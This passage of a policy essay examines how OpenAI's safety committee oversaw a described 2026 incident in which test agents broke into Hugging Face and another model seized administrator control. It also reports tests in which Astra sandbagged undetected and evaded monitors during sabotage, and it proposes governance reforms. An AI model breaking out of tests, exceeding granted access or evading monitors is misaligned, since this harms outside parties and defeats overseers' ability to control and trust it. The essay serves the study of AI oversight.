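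OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An earlier alert might not have been enough to prevent the break-in, since staff had investigated alerts on 27 June and 5 July and the tests had continued or soon resumed. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

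### When the committee was told

The earliest public sign that the committee knew about the incident is the announcement of 21 July, which OpenAI (2026) later updated. The company wrote that it was "regularly briefing our Safety and Security Committee" on the new security controls and their effects. If those briefings had begun by 21 July, the committee heard quickly, within about a day of OpenAI connecting its models to Hugging Face.

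OpenAI has given no date for the first briefing, and its timeline does not mention the committee. The company said staff reported regularly to executives during the response. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures in May, June and early July.

Management could hardly have given the directors a full warning before the break-in, because the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant. The directors might have learned more if the team that saw it in May had gone to them directly, but there is no public evidence that it did. Kolter would have understood such a warning better than almost any director of a large company, but he could not apply his expertise to events he had not heard about.

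If someone had told the committee about the takeover on 5 July, Kolter would have had about two days to ask what would stop the models from finding another flaw, and whether the tests had to resume before anyone knew the answer. Part-time directors can meet that quickly, as Boeing's safety committee did after the door panel blew off in 2024, but only if someone calls them. They could not have supervised every alert from a research system.

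The committee therefore depends on rules that determine which events are reported to it and whether work stops in the meantime. In its technical report, OpenAI promised triggers based on severity, a clearer list of the teams that must respond, and clearer rules on who can stop a test or approve a restart. These changes did not include notifying the committee. OpenAI may have a separate rule for that, but has not published one.

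### Clearing Astra for release

On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test that had led to the break-in, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the research prototype. It also paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks, including some of the training for Astra, the model it planned to release next. It held back its largest training run for longer. On 26 August the company said this run was still on hold, and it restarted it two days later.

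On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time the company had given any model that rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also said its safeguards were sufficient for release, and it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The training run it had just restarted was for later versions, so restarting it was a separate decision from the release.

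It isn't clear what part the committee played in either decision. OpenAI had said on 28 July that it would review its findings about the incident with the committee, but it did not mention the committee in *Path to Astra* or in its summary of Astra's safety two days later. Since a release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes, Astra's release shows only that the committee did not stop it. Its members may have examined the evidence for weeks or just accepted a presentation.

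OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the July incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did.

But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra had better control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. Reading models' reasoning was one of the main protections OpenAI had expanded after July.

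OpenAI replied that these results came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. A director would have had to decide whether Astra's better behaviour outweighed the greater difficulty of monitoring it. Specialists could reasonably disagree about that, since it depends on how far the tests of Astra's behaviour can be trusted. A model that recognized a test might behave well only for that reason.

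OpenAI also said that Astra "was not involved in the Hugging Face incident", which is consistent with its technical report. But according to the same report, another model from Astra's family took administrator control of an OpenAI system on 19 July, using material that the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI points out that this model had different final training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour. The difference may matter a lot, but a director who had read only OpenAI's statement about Astra would not have known to ask about it.

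The committee may also have lacked a fixed standard to apply. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, did not specify safeguards for models rated Critical. The company had planned to add them before any model reached that level. The critics say OpenAI rated Astra Critical without adding them, although it had announced in August that it would update the framework. They describe Astra's safeguards as "improvised at the moment of need". Improvised safeguards can still be good, but management was setting the standard while arguing that it had met it.

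On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that after internal safety tests OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, gave the public explanation. This suggests that management made the decision, but the committee may have asked for it or agreed to it beforehand.

### Staff, access and scope

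The critics' most practical complaint is that the committee consists of part-time directors with no known staff of their own. When Not For Private Gain wrote its report in early September, before Astra's release, the OpenAI Foundation had no chief executive and had made its first full-time hires only in March. The hires it had announced were for grants and general operations.

The group also quotes the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor. When asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His answer is weak evidence about oversight because the question was about research, but it is a strange description of a nonprofit whose committee can halt the company's releases.

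Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The restructuring agreements also require the company to provide the Foundation with staff and resources at no cost, so the committee could get a lot of technical work done without hiring anyone. But these employees work for the managers whom the committee oversees, and some of them design the tests and safeguards that it has to judge. If the committee has no one else, it is asking the company's staff to check their own work.

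OpenAI and its critics may also differ on what the committee is entitled to oversee. The agreements require the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". The committee's right to approve the company's actions is limited to the same issues, so a narrow definition of them would weaken both protections. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter took a broad view, saying the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health. OpenAI has not published its own definition or the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

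The decision to resume testing on 7 July shows why the definition matters. The California memorandum gives the committee oversight of safety practices in developing and releasing models, so the decision seems to fall within its remit, but the staff who made it may have thought of it as restoring a broken service.

One of the critics' complaints is now out of date. In September they noted that Kolter was the only director who sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's, although the agreements required a second such director within a year. Paul Christiano became the second on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring after its first year. He joined six days after Astra's release, so he had no vote on it.

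In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge all developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. His appointment gives the committee more expertise but only one more part-time member.

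OpenAI also added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards on 21 July, the day it disclosed the incident. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY. Both banks are OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain sees as a possible conflict of interest. The banks might want early access to new models, though they also have strong reasons to want an AI supplier whose models do not break into other companies.

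### A letter from dismissed researchers

In October Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee, an internal group of safety leaders and another advisory body. They said in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissals and the way the company had handled them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, an outside evaluation group that investigated the July incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

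The letter gives only one side of a dispute, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for dismissing the three. They deny leaking information to the press and say they believed their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs. Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email to an executive and reported it within minutes. The three acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating.

Even if it did, the effect on other employees matters to the committee. In 2023 much of the old board's evidence about Altman came from two of his executives. If safety staff now think an unwelcome conversation could cost them their jobs, the committee will hear less from everyone except senior managers. The researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first of them in November.

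### Questions the public record leaves open

Outsiders still cannot answer several basic questions about the committee's work in 2026:

- When did it first hear about the models' behaviour in May, June and early July?
- Did anyone consult it before the tests resumed on 7 July or the largest training run restarted on 28 August?
- Which two models did it formally delay, and what changed before their release?
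- What did it see before Astra's release, and did it vote?
- Did it have any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra?
- Who works for it, and can it question employees or inspect test records without going through management?
- How did it respond to the dismissed researchers?

OpenAI could answer some of these questions in the annual public report on its mission that the restructuring agreements require. The first report was due around late October 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Anthropic (2026) has published a comparable report on its public purpose. The report ends with commentary from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

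According to *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general is investigating the July incident, and on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI about its safety incidents and safeguards. Minutes and briefing papers could show what the committee knew before the break-in, but the investigators might never make them public.

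## What effective oversight of a frontier developer would require

OpenAI's safety committee had the power to halt a release and a chair who could read a technical report, but there is no public sign that anyone warned it before the break-in of July 2026. Most proposals for improving this kind of oversight come from banking, aviation and other industries with decades of experience with accidents. Campos and colleagues adapted them for AI developers. In their framework, senior managers make the decisions that create risk, a separate risk officer challenges them, auditors check whether the controls work, and a board committee oversees management's decisions.

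### A committee with its own staff

OpenAI's safety committee may have to depend on the company's employees for technical analysis. A committee could avoid this by employing a few engineers and hiring outside firms, using a budget that the directors control. The engineers would need access to test records without having to ask management each time. No frontier developer seems to have a committee like this.

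A handful of engineers could check a sample of the work done by the roughly 200 people who work on safety at OpenAI, though they couldn't repeat all of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that management's papers contain 40 factual claims each quarter, such as "testers used the final version of the model", and four are wrong. If the committee's staff check five claims at random, they have a 43 per cent chance of picking at least one wrong claim. Over four quarters with the same error rate, the chance rises to 89 per cent. The staff would still have to recognize the error, but managers who don't know which claims the staff will check have a reason to get all of them right.

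The engineers could also become a second management team, so the committee would have to stop them from giving orders. Otherwise, executives could blame the engineers when a decision went badly.

### Internal auditors who report to the board

Some of what went wrong at OpenAI involved ordinary controls. The company had software that could have flagged the models' behaviour but did not run it on the tests. Internal auditors look for gaps like this. They are employees, but they report to the board's audit committee and can investigate any process in the company. At a frontier developer, they could check whether monitoring was switched on and whether staff followed the rules for stopping a test.

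Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that part-time directors who depend on management for information need an independent ally inside the company, and that internal audit can fill that role. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal auditors. But AI developers have been slow to give internal auditors a role in safety. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, seven of 12 developers scored zero for involving them.

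Campos and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors may lack technical expertise. In a separate article on internal audit, Schuett warned that senior managers can capture the auditors. Expertise would have mattered less in July, because an auditor would mostly have had to find out who saw each alert, whom they told and who approved the restart. The auditors could hire specialists for the rest. Capture is harder to prevent, but it is less likely if the committee hires the head of internal audit and sets that person's pay.

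Schuett and colleagues also consider ethics boards, separate groups that advise a company on whether it is acting responsibly. An ethics board could review a release, commission an outside audit or take employees' concerns to the directors. Some companies have had bad experiences with them. Google shut down its advisory council one week after announcing it, because people objected to some of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of 11 members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. An ethics board usually can't force directors to act. Schuett and colleagues also expect it to add little to reviews of risk management at a company that already has internal auditors.

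### A risk officer who does not make the decision

The executive who briefs the board on a model often wants to release it. Campos and colleagues therefore propose a chief risk officer who runs the risk process but makes none of the decisions that create risk. The officer's staff would prepare the board's risk papers, so the people seeking approval would no longer write them.

Anthropic has the best-documented version of this role, but its Responsible Scaling Officer decides together with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is adequate. An officer who shares in the decision has more power than one who can only object. But the officer must then defend that decision to the board, which makes it harder to give the directors an independent opinion of it.

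To have direct access, the officer would need to see the committee without other executives at every meeting, which never happened at Silicon Valley Bank. Only the committee should be able to dismiss the officer.

An officer with no part in decisions may become isolated. Colleagues could stop sharing their plans, or treat safety as somebody else's job. Giving the officer the right to refer any decision to the committee would help. If each referral delayed a release by, say, three days, managers would want to settle disagreements with the officer early. The officer would have to use this right sparingly, because a chief executive can easily portray someone who refers every decision as an obstacle.

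### A protected route for staff warnings

OpenAI ignored concerns that employees had raised about the security of its models months before the break-in, according to a *New York Times* report summarized in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The report also describes company emails in which executives called for faster testing.

Warnings can get lost even if nobody tries to hide them. If five levels of management each pass on 80 per cent of the bad news they receive, only about a third of it reaches the top. A protected route lets an employee skip those levels and write directly to a director or to someone the committee has appointed.

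California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give certain safety employees an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company. The developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report. This is one of the few legal requirements that bring unwelcome information to a frontier developer's board. But a quarterly update could reach directors after an incident is over. In 2026, less than three weeks passed between the alert of 26 June and the end of the break-in at Hugging Face.

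Directors might reasonably worry about receiving dozens of reports, some of them personal grievances. Someone independent of management could sort them, as long as the committee saw the total number and the full text of any report about a current test or a planned release.

Anonymity is a harder problem, since a manager can often guess which member of a five-person team wrote a technical warning. The committee would need to track what later happened to people who used the reporting route, including any dismissals. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Employees who share that fear won't use the route, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

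### Events that directors must hear about

The other reforms work too slowly if nobody tells the directors when something goes wrong. A board can decide in advance which events staff must report to it, how quickly, and whether work stops in the meantime. Campos and colleagues recommend similar rules for managers. Under these rules, if a measure of danger crosses a set level, the safeguards must meet a matching standard, and development stops if they can't. In one of their hypothetical examples, a company whose model scores 60 per cent on a hacking benchmark may keep the model only if its security meets a specified level.

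A list for directors might look like this:

| Event | Directors hear within | Until they respond |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a system that a test was meant to keep it out of | 24 hours | The test stays off |
| A model crosses a danger threshold before its safeguards are ready | 24 hours | Staff stop using the model |
| Someone steals a model or gains access to its files | 24 hours | The affected systems stay closed |
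| The risk officer or a test leader objects to a release | Two days before the decision | The release waits |
| Management wants to weaken a test or threshold | Before the change | The old rule applies |

Under the first rule, OpenAI's directors would have heard in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, when an internal team noticed that the models had reached the internet. But someone on that team would have had to recognize that the rule applied, so the rule has to describe visible events, such as internet access, and not use terms such as "serious incident".

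False alarms would take up directors' time. Twenty half-hour calls a year would take ten hours, more than half of the 16 hours one British director said he had for an entire company. One committee member could take each call first and bring in the others only when necessary. That member could still misjudge an alarm, as OpenAI's on-call staff did, but unlike them would not be trying to finish a test.

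SB 53 already gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the authorities, and 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. When the federal government's AI task force started work in October, it also told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Unless a board has its own list of incidents it must be told about, it could learn of one later than the authorities.

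### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to test most models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has since become one of OpenAI's evaluators, so it benefits from this argument, but it is correct about July because OpenAI never planned to release the prototype responsible for most of the attack.

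Anthropic was the first of the two companies to give evaluators inside access. In October 2026, it gave six people from the nonprofit METR employee-like access, along with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

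Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the removal and to indicate which findings depended on the missing evidence.

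A public summary can also sound more certain than the document behind it. In an August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a great deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement was defensible, because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a director who read only that statement wouldn't have known how close to two the company's estimate was.

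OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, and MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

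Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions.

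Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes directly to the committee. So the directors should learn things about unreleased models that the public will not. This matters because an unreleased model did most of the damage in July. It is less clear whether Anthropic's directors and trustees routinely receive METR's unredacted findings.

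*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR as a whole would probably have to step aside if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

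Critics are right that METR has limited authority, but evaluators need less authority if they report to directors who have it. A company could also require the board's consent before management ended an evaluator's access or refused an important request. The social ties are harder to address, because few people can do this work and many know one another. Rotating evaluators would help a little, as would having two groups examine the same question separately.

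### What laws and voluntary commitments ask of boards

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. Besides giving directors the quarterly staff reports, SB 53 could affect them indirectly, because a frontier developer that ignores its framework may now be breaking the law. SolarWinds had not broken a law, so directors who knowingly allow a violation would probably have a weaker defence in Delaware than SolarWinds's directors had.

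A company can reduce the risk of being found in violation of its safety framework by writing the framework vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and noted that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar transparency requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state. It places these duties on the company and does not prescribe how the board should oversee them.

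The European Union's Code of Practice goes further. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, for example to the board's risk or audit committee. They must also make someone responsible for assuring that body that the company's controls are adequate, and give the people in these roles suitable resources. This is close to what Campos and colleagues propose, but signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

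The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only one of the four designed around a board committee at each of the leading American developers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee of directors receives reports from all three and ensures the company fixes the problems.

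The six companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline, so a company could hire one on the last day of December and hold the committee meeting a month later, before the auditor had found anything.

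In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the Accord's commitments "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism.

### An invented release decision

In this invented example, a developer wants to release a model next Tuesday. The developer's safety framework prohibits a general release if the model can complete more than 10 per cent of a set of realistic hacking tasks. The directors could receive either of two papers about the model.

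| | One-page summary | Fuller paper |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking test | Green: below the limit | The model completed 3 of 40 tasks, and the previous model completed none |
| Gaps in testing | | Testers had nine days, did not try tools that customers will connect, and tested a version from before the final training |
| Safeguards | Green: filters block 99.5 per cent of harmful requests | The company's own staff wrote all the requests |
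| Staff views | Safety team consulted | Two of the 11 testers oppose release because the model often seemed to recognize the tests |
| Outside evaluator | External review complete | Had five days, thinks the model is close to the limit, and favours starting with vetted customers |
| What would reverse the decision | | A success rate above 10 per cent in a larger test |

Nothing in the summary is false, since three out of 40 is 7.5 per cent, which is below the limit. But if the tasks are equally hard, a model with a true success rate of exactly 10 per cent would complete three or fewer about 42 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 15 per cent about 13 per cent of the time. Directors who saw "3 of 40" could ask how sure the testers were that the model was below the limit, even if they couldn't do this calculation themselves, but they would have no reason to ask if they saw only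 "green".

With the fuller paper, the board could instead limit the release to vetted customers for four weeks while the testers run 200 tasks on the final version, using the tools that customers will connect. Suppose this delays $30 million of sales. If the model completes 15 of the 200 tasks, its success rate is again 7.5 per cent, but a model exactly at the limit would complete 15 or fewer only about 14 per cent of the time. The directors might still disagree about whether the extra confidence is worth the delay, but they are equipped to make that judgement.

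Before a model is released, the board should agree on what result would make it reverse the decision to release. Once customers depend on the model, managers will find it easier to argue that a result slightly outside the limit is acceptable. The board should also agree on what happens if the limit is crossed, such as ending general access within 24 hours.

The two testers and the evaluator should write their own paragraphs, because a manager who summarizes an objection can soften it. Deliberately ignoring an objection would be a greater legal danger than having it in writing, though lawyers may worry that a written objection would help someone sue the company later. In the Boeing case, the Delaware court treated candid board papers as a possible sign that the reporting system was working.

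### Would a well-informed board act?

Some critics think all this misses the main problem, because a board that fully understands the danger still has competitors. Suppose two developers each have a model that needs three more months of safety work. If both wait or neither does, each earns $10 billion. If only one waits, it earns $7 billion and its rival earns $13 billion. Whatever the other company does, each earns $3 billion more by releasing now. Both therefore release, earn the same $10 billion they would have earned if both had waited, and expose the public to the extra risk.

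Better board papers would not change those figures. Directors who gave enough weight to outsiders could accept the loss, and on safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI's commercial company must consider only its mission. But even they could argue in good faith that waiting would let a less careful rival take the market. In 2023, OpenAI's board discovered that employees and a major investor could overturn its decision within days.

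A government can make both companies wait. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, says only legal liability, regulation and "fundamentally changing the race dynamics" can reduce the risks. Campos and colleagues, who designed much of the board structure described above, also think regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable.

The US government has so far taken on only part of this job. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But President Trump opposes federal legislation, and Congress is deadlocked. For now, boards are making decisions that critics would rather leave to regulators.

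The critics' case is strongest for decisions in which a company would have to give up its lead for safety. No board reform is likely to make one developer hold back a profitable model for a year while its rivals release theirs. The critics' case is weaker for failures like the one in July. OpenAI gained nothing from the break-in at Hugging Face, and passing on the early warnings would have had almost no downside for the company. Competition may still have played a part, since executives wanted faster testing. But a board that had heard about the internet access in May could have insisted on a safer test without giving up the model.

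Regulators would also depend on companies for much of their information, and they can make the same mistakes as directors. The Federal Aviation Administration did so when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash.
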